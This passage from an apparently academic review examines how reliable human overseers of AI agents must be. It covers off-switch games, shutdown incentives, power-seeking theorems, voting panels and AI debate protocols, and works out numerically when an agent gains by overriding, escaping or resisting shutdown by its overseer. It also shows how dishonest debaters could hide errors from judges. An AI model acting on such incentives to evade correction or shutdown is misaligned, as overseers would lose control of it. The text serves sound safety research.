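Results on simpler algorithms are mixed. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that an agent can follow its current best estimate without deliberate exploration, but the regret bound contains a factor of e^(2η), where η measures how freely the agent may depart from its starting policy. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) replaces this kind of factor with η. Its guarantee applies only once d² × log(T/d) exceeds about log(1/δ)/κ, where d is the number of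 features, T is the length of the run, δ is the chance that the bound fails and κ is the minimum slope of the preference curve. A wide range of preferences no longer inflates the regret, but the theorem can require a much longer run because 1/κ grows exponentially with that range.

Chen and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations and token-by-token rewards to future work. Total rewards get large in long tasks, so they have removed the exponential only from the cases where horizon matters least. A designer can avoid saturation by showing raters short clips, as Christiano and colleagues did, but the raters then have to guess the long-run consequences from a few seconds of behaviour.

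### Errors that do not average out

Random errors average out when a learner collects enough answers, but biases do not. If plan A is better by 0.5 units and everyone undervalues it by 1, people choose it 38% of the time when β is 1. More answers only make the learner more confident that A is worse. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves that a standard method can have needlessly high regret if it treats all feedback as though it came from an ideal judge.

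*Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and found that the biases harmed the inferred rewards far more when the learner wrongly assumed noisy rationality than when it knew about the biases. One simulated person could see at most four steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward because a better one was out of sight. The learner that assumed noisy rationality concluded that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

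In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that, in the worst case, a nearly correct model of a person does not give a nearly correct reward. They construct a hypothetical person who fits the model except under a small set of possible goals. Under those goals, the person becomes a billion times likelier to choose an action almost identical to the one the learner has observed. This range of actions can be so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes, yet a learner that assumes the model is correct infers entirely the wrong goal. Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to behave like this.

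They also prove a reassuring result under an extra condition. Roughly, raising the reward for chocolate must never make someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. The average squared error in the inferred reward is then at most a constant times the gap between the person's behaviour and the model.

That gap can widen with the horizon. If the person discounts the future differently than the learner assumes, Hong and colleagues' bound on the gap is proportional to the difference between the two planning horizons. For a person who plans 100 steps ahead, raising the learner's assumed horizon from 1,000 steps to 10,000 makes the bound 11 times as large. If the person has false beliefs about what actions lead to, the bound grows with the square of the horizon, so keeping it fixed over a horizon 10 times as long would require beliefs 100 times as accurate. These are upper limits, and the actual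 gap may grow more slowly, but they imply a different requirement from Kosoy's theorem. The overseer needs more accurate beliefs about the world as the horizon lengthens, and a higher β would not supply them.

Skalse and Abate use a stricter test and reach a harsher conclusion. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank every policy identically, to 1. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can have β wrong by any amount and still recover the right ranking, because a wrong β only scales all the rewards by the same factor. But an error of any size in γ can put the inferred reward at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one, which means the two are almost unrelated.

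A small error in γ can cause a large error in the inferred rewards. Suppose entering a room gives a reward of 990 and leaving it one step later gives a penalty of 1,000. The visit is worth 0 to someone with γ = 0.99, because the later penalty counts as 990, but it is worth 10 to someone with γ = 0.98. A learner that sees a person ignore the room, and wrongly believes the person's γ is 0.98, will infer the wrong rewards. Multiplying both the reward and the penalty by 100 makes the error 100 times larger without changing the person's behaviour.

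Skalse and Abate prove the same for errors about how the environment works. They also show that, for any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward, two very different reward functions can produce almost identical behaviour, so a learner that slightly misreads the behaviour can confuse them. All these results concern the worst case over every possible reward function, and Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out strange ones might avoid some of the trouble. Still, the learner has to get the overseer's own planning horizon right, while the overseer's β, on which the advisor theorems concentrate, is the number it can most safely get wrong. A wrong β does misstate how much is at stake, which matters to an agent deciding whether a question is worth asking.

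### Behaviour alone does not reveal reliability

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner cannot work out a person's biases and goals together without further assumptions, however much behaviour it observes. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour. Many splits fit the same behaviour perfectly. The person may want nothing and act by fixed habit, or may want exactly to do whatever they do at each moment. They may even want the opposite of what they seem to want and be perfectly bad at getting it, so someone who carefully avoids a cliff could be trying to fall.

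Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy for such ambiguity, does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the absurd splits are among the simplest, since each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible account of human goals and biases is more complicated, and reversing both its goals and its planner gives an account that is about as complicated. An agent that picks the wrong split could incur at least half the maximum possible loss. To pick the right one, it needs what they call normative assumptions, such as that people generally don't want to be hurt, which it cannot learn from observing behaviour alone, however much it observes.

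The argument also applies to measuring reliability. An error is a departure from what someone wants, so an agent cannot estimate an overseer's error rate from their behaviour without assuming something about their goals. Knox and colleagues could count errors because they had set the goal themselves and explained it in dollars. Nobody can count errors this way when only the overseer knows the goal.

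### When the model is good enough

Models that assume noisy rationality have nevertheless worked well in practice. Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots with between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per task, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did. One simulated robot learned a backflip from about an hour of comparisons. In Knox and colleagues' delivery task, summed reward predicted people's answers worse than regret did, but both models led to near-optimal driving when trained on about 180 answers or more. The summed-reward model did so only with an extra batch of clips that the researchers had chosen to improve its performance. Without those clips, the van drove worse than one moving at random.

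Small departures from the model also seem to cause limited error outside contrived cases. Hong and colleagues recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the learner's model of the players more accurate, the learner's error about the goal shrank steadily, with no sudden failures.

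The alternatives to noisy-rational models are often worse or harder to use. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that noisy rationality tolerates many kinds of error about people, while assuming that people choose perfectly tolerates none. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that regret fits people better, but that summed reward is simpler to work with and has been studied much more, and that the main method for fine-tuning language models follows from either one.

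This evidence comes from tasks in which an overseer's mistake wastes a little training time, so it is almost no help in estimating how often people make ruinous choices. The data from the delivery task also exclude such choices by design. Hitting a sheep was the worst possible outcome, and Knox and colleagues discarded all the answers of anyone who preferred a clip with a collision to one without. They reasonably assumed that the person had misunderstood the task or wasn't paying attention. An agent that acts on its overseer's answers has no such filter, and misunderstanding and inattention are two of the most likely reasons a person would approve something irreversible.

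## When does an agent gain by overriding a fallible overseer?

The agents in the advisor and mentor theorems ask for help because their algorithms require it. An agent free to ignore its overseer may do better by doing so, even if it has exactly the same goals, because the overseer makes mistakes. An agent with different goals can gain by overriding even an overseer who never makes mistakes. Planning further ahead does not necessarily strengthen the incentive that comes from the overseer's mistakes alone, but it does increase how much an agent with different goals would give up to stay in control.

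### Acting, stopping or asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a single decision. An agent is considering an action worth U to a human, but it does not know U, which may be positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The agent's only aim is to serve her goals, but she cannot write them down precisely.

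If the overseer always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than acting or stopping without it, because she allows good actions and stops harmful ones. Waiting is strictly better whenever the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative, however confident it is about which. But if her decision has nothing to do with U, waiting only yields a mixture of acting and stopping, and the agent does at least as well by choosing the better of the two itself.

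Now suppose she errs with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. Let G be the agent's expected gain from the action, counting harmful outcomes as zero, and L the expected loss, counting beneficial outcomes as zero. Acting at once is worth G − L. Waiting is worth (1 − p)G − pL, because she allows good actions with probability 1 − p and harmful ones with probability p. Waiting is therefore better than acting if

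p < L / (G + L).

This condition applies when the agent expects the action to do more good than harm. Otherwise, its best alternative is to stop, and the condition becomes p < G / (G + L). *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

If the agent's estimate of U follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, G is about 1.083 and L about 0.083, so the agent does better by deferring only if p is below 7.1%. This limit falls quickly as the agent becomes more confident.

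| Mean of the estimate, in standard deviations above zero | Chance that the action is harmful | Deferring pays if the overseer's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 16% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.42% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.013% |

An agent can have reason to ignore an overseer it believes is probably right. Suppose it estimates an action's value at two standard deviations above zero, and the overseer errs 1% of the time. If she tells it to stop, the agent should conclude that the action has a 70% chance of being harmful. But in this distribution the harmful outcomes are mostly mild and the good ones large, so the action's expected value is still about 0.36 standard deviations above zero.

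If the agent is certain that the action is good, L is zero and it defers only to a perfect overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. They warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. Designers cannot solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because it would then choose badly which actions to propose.

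### What a longer horizon changes

Multiplying every possible gain and loss by the same factor leaves L / (G + L) unchanged. So if a longer horizon only scales up the stakes in this way, an overseer with a fixed error rate does not need to be more reliable for the agent to defer.

The overseer's error rate may depend on the stakes, as in the noisy-rational model. Suppose the agent's estimate has a mean and standard deviation of 1, and the overseer has β = 1. Deferring is then worth about 0.13 less than acting at once. If all the stakes are ten times larger and β is still 1, deferring is worth about 0.79 more than acting at once, because the overseer now rarely makes a serious mistake. An overseer who notices stakes only as percentages of the total would not improve in this way, because those percentages stay the same when all the stakes grow together.

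Planning further ahead can also affect how confident the agent is. Suppose its estimate for each step of a plan has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are independent. The mean for the whole plan is one standard deviation above zero at 100 steps and two at 400, so the tolerable error rate for the overseer falls from 7.1% to 0.42%. If the agent is instead unsure about the goal, the same mistake affects every step, so the mean and standard deviation grow in proportion and the tolerable error rate stays the same. This second case seems closer to the off-switch game, in which the agent is unsure what the human wants.

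The number of interventions matters if escaping oversight carries a fixed loss. At two standard deviations, an agent whose overseer errs 1% of the time gains about 0.012 standard deviations per decision by acting alone. If the loss from escaping is one standard deviation, the agent comes out ahead only if it expects at least 86 such decisions. If the overseer errs 0.3% of the time, the agent never gains by escaping.

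The game also assumes that the agent cannot influence the overseer's answer. If it can, the answer tells the agent less about whether the action is good, and the agent gains more from a favourable answer when more future reward depends on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention as another limitation that the overseer is the agent's only source of information about the goal. An agent with other sources might prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that giving either the agent or the overseer more information can make the agent defer less.

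Finally, a longer horizon may raise some stakes more than others. Suppose an action gains one step's reward but has a 1-in-100,000 chance of leading to a trap that loses the whole horizon's reward. At a horizon of 100 steps, the agent should defer only to an overseer who errs less than 0.1% of the time. At 10,000 steps, this limit rises to 9% because the possible loss is 100 times larger while the gain is unchanged.

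This assumes the overseer can block one action and let the agent continue. If she can only shut the agent down permanently, a mistaken intervention also loses the whole horizon. If the trap is worse than shutdown by the same amount that normal operation is better than shutdown, the limit is 0.001% at any horizon. The agent can therefore tolerate far more mistakes from an overseer whose interventions are reversible.

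### Obeying an imperfect human

The off-switch game takes the agent's uncertainty as given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study an agent that learns the goal from a series of orders, each of which it may obey or disobey. They prove that if this agent has a correct model of the human and uses what it has learned optimally, it expects to do at least as well at every step as an agent that always obeys. The learning agent always obeys only if the human is perfectly rational.

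As the agent sees more orders, it works out the goal and eventually obeys only when the order is the best action. If an overseer gives the best order 90% of the time, the agent ends up obeying 90% of the time, and the overseer benefits from the disobedience. The agent can eventually gain more by disobeying when the orders are worse, but it also learns more slowly from them. Each decision in this model is independent of the next, so obedience falls as the agent sees more orders, whatever its planning horizon.

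The result changes if the agent's model of human values omits something people care about. Suppose a delivery agent assumes that people care only about speed and cost, and its overseer orders a slower, more expensive route to avoid waking residents. This route can't be the best one under the agent's model, so the agent treats a sensible order as a mistake. In simulations with ten features of value, Milli and colleagues found that agents whose models lacked some of these features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. Agents whose models included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still got the full benefit of autonomy.

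A more reliable overseer would not correct such an agent, because its behaviour depends on how often it *thinks* the overseer errs. Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the agent obeys every order and checks whether it would have followed each one if judging that order in isolation. If it would often have refused, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. A trial of ten orders improved the results of agents whose models were missing features and did not worsen the results of other agents in the long run. Milli and colleagues advise making agents err on the side of obedience for now.

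### How much a patient agent will pay to stay on

All of this assumes that the agent is trying to do what the human wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that building such an agent is a difficult open problem. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) drops the assumption and asks what agents with other goals would sacrifice to influence whether a shutdown button is pressed.

His example is an agent that discovers facts. To be useful it should have some patience, so suppose it prefers discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. Suppose it also doesn't care whether it shuts down now or after one more step in which it discovers nothing. Then it must prefer a plan where it discovers nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second before shutting down to one where it discovers 50 facts at the first step and shuts down immediately. So it would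 give up 50 facts to postpone the shutdown by one step.

Thornley's general theorem shows that an agent willing to trade less now for more later will, in the corresponding cases, make sacrifices either to prevent or to cause the pressing of the shutdown button. More patient agents will sacrifice more. For example, an agent that earns 1 unit per step, and nothing after shutdown, would give up as many as 99 units to avoid being shut down at the next step if its discount factor γ is 0.99, and as many as 9,999 if γ is 0.9999. The amount it would give up grows in proportion to its planning horizon.

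The theorem does not imply that the agent will interfere, since the drawbacks of interfering may outweigh the benefits for the agent. Thornley considers whether people can always keep those drawbacks large enough to deter it. In this example, they would have to make them a hundred times larger when the horizon becomes a hundred times longer. He also considers training the agent to dislike interfering, but thinks nobody can currently verify that such an aversion is general and strong enough.

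The theorem assumes that the agent can rank any two courses of events, that its rankings are consistent and don't depend on what else is available, and that it cares only about how well it does at each step and when it shuts down. Thornley hopes to train agents that break the first assumption by having no preference between runs of different lengths. (Making them less patient is another option, though it also makes them less useful.) Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent with no preference about length, which chooses at random between a short run and a long one, may forgo any amount of useful work that only the long run allows.

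Thorstad also criticises a simpler theorem of Thornley's, that an agent that prefers to stay on will try to prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent might prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that respects people's wishes also has a reason to comply.

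This is a good reply for agents that care what people want, and the off-switch condition shows how reliable the request has to be. It does not help with an agent that cares only about discovering facts, because a request to stop gives it no evidence about how many facts it would find. Thorstad thinks those who predict catastrophe have yet to show that real agents will be so indifferent to human wishes.

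### Do most goals favour staying on?

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, try to avoid assuming any particular goal. They define an agent's power in a state as the average reward per step it could obtain from there by acting optimally, averaged over a range of possible goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a permanent shutdown state has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to another state and stay there has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such rewards averages 2/3.

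Suppose one choice offers all the options of another, once the states are relabelled, and possibly more. That choice is then provably optimal for at least as many goals, counting every way of rearranging the rewards among the states. Shutdown offers only one future, so in many environments most goals favour staying on.

The theorem holds at every discount rate, as Thorstad's restatement in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes clear. It therefore does not show that patience makes agents seek power, but patience can make the imbalance larger. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a hallway that leads to ten rooms, and it can stay in any of them. If every reward is random, an agent that considers only the next reward prefers shutdown half the time. An agent that barely discounts future rewards compares shutdown with the best of the ten rooms, so it prefers shutdown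 only 1 time in 11.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that short-sighted agents might accumulate short-term power and patient ones long-term power. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Their theorems concern agents that act optimally, and they leave extending the results to learned policies for future work.

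Thorstad argues that none of this shows that AI agents would disempower humanity. In the theorem, power means the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent could use that ability to save whales, for example. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. By the same theorem, most goals would then favour counting sheep forever. So either agents are easy to divert, or counting states is a poor guide to what they will do.

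Thorstad's strongest point is that designers do not choose goals by rearranging rewards at random. A later theorem by Krakovna and Kramar tries to account for training by assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. If the agent discounts future rewards little enough, any such function that favours shutdown in a new situation has a counterpart that favours staying on. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible. He argues that an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never seen one. The theorems therefore identify an incentive but do not establish how likely a trained agent is to have it.

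### Agents that plan further than people

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that if developers tell an advanced agent to maximise its reward, and people sometimes withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove people from the loop if it gets the chance. They consider this especially dangerous in reinforcement learning agents that plan over long horizons far more effectively than humans, but think the incentive extends to long-term planning agents in general. Because they also think tests of sufficiently capable agents are unlikely to reveal it, they would prohibit developers from building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

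A longer horizon increases an agent's incentive to override its overseer because the agent would control its reward for longer. Suppose an agent can earn 1 unit per step, and its overseer withholds 1% of this for good reasons and another 0.1% by mistake. Ignoring discounting, an agent that took permanent control of its reward would gain 1.1 units over 100 steps and 110 over 10,000. If it had to give up 50 units to take control, it would gain overall only with the longer horizon.

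The argument assumes that the agent cares about future reward, understands that people control it, and has a real opportunity to take over. It also assumes that good behaviour earns less reward than taking control, since the agent could avoid most of the penalties by behaving well. How training affects these incentives is disputed. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Paul Christiano's counterargument that training which rewards deference could make an agent stably willing to accept correction, and concludes that no existing result settles the question. What to regulate is also disputed. *Position* (2025) shares the concern about existential risk from agents but would base regulation on the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously.

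### What a more reliable overseer can fix

If an agent wants what its overseer wants, its reason for overriding them is that they make mistakes. Reducing p below L / (G + L) removes the incentive, provided the agent has a sound model of the overseer's goals and knows that the overseer has improved. In the earlier example with an estimate two standard deviations above zero, reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.3% is enough.

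The overseer's mistakes account for only part of the reward that a purely reward-maximizing agent loses under supervision. In the example with withheld reward, the agent gains 110 units over 10,000 steps by taking control. If the overseer stopped making mistakes, the gain would fall to 100, all of it from avoiding penalties the agent deserved. If the overseer had been catching only half of the agent's misconduct and began to catch it all, the gain would rise to 200 unless the agent behaved better. Making the overseer more reliable can therefore strengthen the agent's incentive to escape oversight, even though it makes the oversight more useful.

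Similarly, if the fact-discovering agent would lose 9,999 units by shutting down, it loses them whether the shutdown decision was right or wrong. An overseer's accuracy can change such an agent's behaviour only by affecting the agent's goals, what it can do or how often people have to intervene.

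## Can several unreliable checks add up to a reliable one?

A limit of 5 fatal errors per million decisions seems out of reach for any one person, but a group might meet it. If several people check each decision and their mistakes are independent, the group errs far less often than its members do. As the horizon lengthens, the group has to grow only slowly, and no member has to become more reliable. But this depends on independence, and people who look at the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes.

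### What a majority can do

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes fail. His simplest answer was to run three copies of a machine and accept whatever at least two report. If each copy is wrong with probability η and the errors are independent, two or more are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. For copies that are wrong 10% of the time, this is 2.8%.

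The part that compares the three reports can fail too, so the result is never more reliable than that last part. To get past this limit, von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of wires, and counted a bundle as "yes" if at least 93% of its wires were active and "no" if at most 7% were. If each part fails 0.5% of the time, an operation fails about 3% of the time with bundles of 1,000 wires and about 3 times in 10 billion with bundles of 10,000. In a panel of overseers, the last part counts the votes and acts on the verdict, a job simple enough for software.

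The Marquis de Condorcet had published a similar result about people in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that it concerns voters who choose between two answers. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above 1/2, and their errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the number of voters grows.

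If each reviewer is right 90% of the time, a majority vote is wrong on 2.8% of decisions with 3 reviewers, 0.86% with 5, 0.27% with 7 and 0.09% with 9. Each extra pair of reviewers cuts the error rate to about a third, so the number of reviewers needed per decision grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions. A panel can save work by voting one at a time and stopping once one answer has a large enough lead. The table gives the number of reviewers needed to stay within a 5% error budget if every error is irreversible.

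| Decisions | Errors per million allowed | Reviewers per decision, simple majority | Average votes per decision, stopping at a set lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 513 | 11 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 19 | 7.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 29 | 10 |

Even with early stopping, the total number of votes grows slightly faster than the number of decisions, so a million decisions would take about 10 million votes.

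Voting can also raise the rationality parameter β. If noisy-rational reviewers choose between two options and stop when one leads by k votes, the panel behaves exactly like a single reviewer whose β is k times as large. Voting could therefore provide the rising β that Kosoy's t^(2/3) theorem requires, but the number of votes would grow much faster than the logarithm of the horizon. If each reviewer's β stays at 100, lengthening the horizon from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000 would raise the required lead from 1 vote to 100. Reaching that lead takes about 100 votes when one option is clearly better and about 10,000 when the two are nearly equal.

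### Blind spots that reviewers share

Votes can be correlated even when they are cast by secret ballot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes, because they heard the same witnesses, learned the same methods or worked in the same noisy room.

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) modifies Condorcet's theorem for jurors who share evidence. It proves that as such a jury grows, its chance of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, however good the jurors are at interpreting it. Suppose the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and every juror finds it damning. Adding jurors won't help, because they will all see the same hair.

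Suppose each reviewer is still right 90% of the time, but 1% of cases contain something they all get wrong. Their other errors are independent.

| Reviewers | Majority's error rate if all errors are independent | Majority's error rate with a 1% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 1.6% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 1.1% |
| 19 | 0.0004% | 1.0% |

With three reviewers, the blind spot has little effect on the error rate, but with nine it causes nearly all the errors, so adding more reviewers barely helps. An error rate of 1% uses up a 5% budget in about five irreversible decisions. Staying within that budget over 10,000 such decisions would require a blind spot of no more than about 5 cases per million. The required reliability therefore still rises with the number of decisions, but it now applies to the errors that reviewers share.

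In misleading cases, a larger panel can reduce accuracy. If each reviewer has only a 40% chance of getting such a case right, a majority of nine gets it right 27% of the time.

Reviewers of an agent's work may all read the same log, or a summary that the agent wrote. If the log omits something, every reader misses it. Condorcet's result applies better when each juror has separate evidence, so one reviewer who reruns the tests or inspects the affected system may add more than ten who reread the log.

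Von Neumann's calculations assumed that each part fails at a constant rate, whatever its inputs and history, which he called unrealistic. He also warned that when a machine's outputs feed back into its inputs, it can preserve a mistake instead of correcting it. Reviewers who see each other's verdicts before giving their own could preserve mistakes in the same way.

### When most reviewers miss the fault

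Majority voting also fails when each reviewer is more likely than not to miss a problem, because it makes detection even less likely. Suppose each reviewer notices a silent defect (a fault that the visible checks do not reveal) 8% of the time, a rate that researchers have found among people reviewing an agent's work. A majority of three reviewers would then notice it 1.8% of the time, and a majority of five 0.45%.

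The alternative is to stop the work if any reviewer flags it. 36 independent reviewers would then catch the defect 95% of the time, and each tenfold reduction in missed defects would take another 28. But false alarms also accumulate. If each reviewer wrongly flags 1% of sound work, the 36 together flag 30% of it, and if each wrongly flags 5%, they flag 84%. Someone then has to decide which alarms are real, so the process again depends on one person who can be wrong.

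A rule between these extremes works better. With 100 reviewers who each flag 8% of defective work and 1% of sound work, requiring four flags catches 96% of the defects and stops under 2% of the sound work. Reviewers therefore don't have to be right more than half the time, as long as they flag bad work more often than good work and enough of them judge independently. Few projects can spare 100 reviewers for one decision. It may take less effort to have a reviewer who finds a defect show it to the others, since a defect is often much easier to confirm than to find.

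### Reliability amplification

In 2016, Paul Christiano discussed a related problem with combining many weak decision-makers into a stronger one, which is that their chances of failure add up. If ten copies of a decision-maker each contribute part of an answer and each has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, the answer is bad almost 10% of the time. Christiano used the term "reliability amplification" for turning a decision-maker that usually works into one that works much more often.

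In his scheme, three copies talk and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the scheme picks at random among those with the most votes. If each copy goes wrong 1% of the time, two or more go wrong together only 0.03% of the time, and exactly one goes wrong about 3% of the time. If the two good copies cannot tell good proposals from bad ones, the bad proposal wins in a third of the cases where one copy goes wrong, so the failure rate is still about 1%. The rate falls if the good copies can judge proposals any better than chance.

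Long plans make it harder to get reliability from several unreliable copies. Three good copies may each have a different plan, so choosing one copy's first action commits the group to that copy's plan. If that copy fails later, the others can't continue its plan. They would need a shared plan detailed enough for any of them to carry out without the copy that wrote it.

Open-ended decisions raise a similar difficulty. When a computer repeats a calculation three times, voting works because the correct copies all give the same answer. Christiano imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks at random. If the copies with good answers cannot agree on one of them, voting cannot identify the bad answer or reduce the failure rate below 1%.

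The copies must also be about equally capable, because a much cleverer bad copy could talk the others into a harmful choice whose faults they cannot see. Voting makes a wrong answer more likely on any question that most copies get wrong. Christiano treated such questions as a separate problem and thought reliability amplification itself was probably possible.

### Debates that a human can judge

Another approach is to give the human less to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to argue about a question in short statements. A human then decides which system was more truthful and useful.

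*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that in some debates the number of human judgments need not grow with the length of the work. One system writes out every step of its reasoning, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the human checks only that step. An honest critic can point to an error if there is one, and every challenge fails if there is none. The honest system needs little more computing power than the task itself. A person could check a long contract this way by judging a few sentences.

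If the judge errs at random on one disputed step in 1,000, the result is wrong in at most about one debate in 1,000, whether the work has 100 steps or a million. Someone who had to approve all million steps at that error rate would make about 1,000 mistakes. A long-running agent may still need many debates, and each one adds to the overall chance of error.

The simplest theorem assumes a judge who always gives the same answer to the same question. For a judge whose answers vary, the number of judgments needed grows as K², where K is defined so that shifting the probability of each answer by one percentage point shifts the final result by at most K points. Even at K = 1, the constants in the published protocol imply roughly 20 million judgments of the disputed step, though a tighter proof could probably lower this a great deal. With that many judgments, a correct claim wins at least 60% of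 debates and a false one at most 40%. To reduce the error rate to 5 per million, a designer would have to repeat the debate nearly 500 times and take the majority result.

K can be as large as the number of steps, T. It is about T when a single wrong step makes the task fail, and the theorem then requires about T² judgments, which is more than checking every step would take. The theorem saves work only when K grows more slowly than √T. When the judge's answers vary, it therefore offers little help with long tasks in which every step is critical, and those tasks also demand the most from an overseer.

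Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate works when the judge is consistently wrong about some questions. Random errors matter less when the judge has only one step to check, but the debaters choose that step. A dishonest system could hide its error in a step that the judge would wrongly accept, and a dishonest critic could challenge a sound step that the judge would wrongly reject. A judge who is consistently wrong about 1% of steps could therefore get far more than 1% of debates wrong.

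The theorem also requires the first system to produce a complete argument that a person could have checked, given enough time. In software, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. Earlier protocols avoided this by letting a debater split a claim into smaller claims, argue about one of them, and split that one in turn. But a dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can find the false one, even if both sides know there is one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose in experiments as well as in theory.

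*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the critic's task. One system, the prover, splits its claim into parts, and the critic, called the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick a probability it says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. The estimator doesn't have to locate the flaw. For example, if the code has a bug that neither side can find, the estimator can give the prover's claims low probabilities, and the prover cannot show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

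An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a similar amount of computing power. An honest prover can win only if it has a stable argument, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't greatly change the conclusion. Long chains of reasoning easily fail this test. If a conclusion needs 100 independent claims to be true, lowering each from 100% to 99% lowers the conclusion to 37%. The protocol rejects such arguments even when they are correct, so it loses some useful work but does not accept false claims because of them. (An early version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three later co-authors found and fixed.)

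Both protocols are mainly ways to train AI systems, and people make their judgments during training. Under the 2023 protocol, people trust a trained system's answer as long as its critic raises no objection. The 2025 guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a rare answer could still do irreversible damage. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols for similar tasks in which a single system must prove its answer without an opponent.

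### Voting through a million steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. A larger disk can never go on top of a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

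The researchers used a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for every move. Each copy saw the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position, and had to give the next move and the resulting position. The system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments), because confused answers tended to have one of these faults.

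The system made all the moves without an error. If each answer is wrong one time in 1,000 and the errors are independent, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 0.1% chance of any error in the whole run, compared with about 65% for a lead of two. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The run used at least three answers per move, or over 3 million in total.

The cost stayed low only because the copies voted after every move. If each copy had made 10,000 moves before a vote, two copies would rarely have produced the same correct sequence, and the cost would have been over 10,000 times higher by the researchers' formula.

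Even here, errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two answers should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. Both were wrong far more often when the researchers accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. One move needed 18 votes, and in the wrong answers Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model mistook the bottom disk of a stack for the top one. The correct answer still won, but if the model had made that mistake more often than not, further votes would have confirmed the wrong move.

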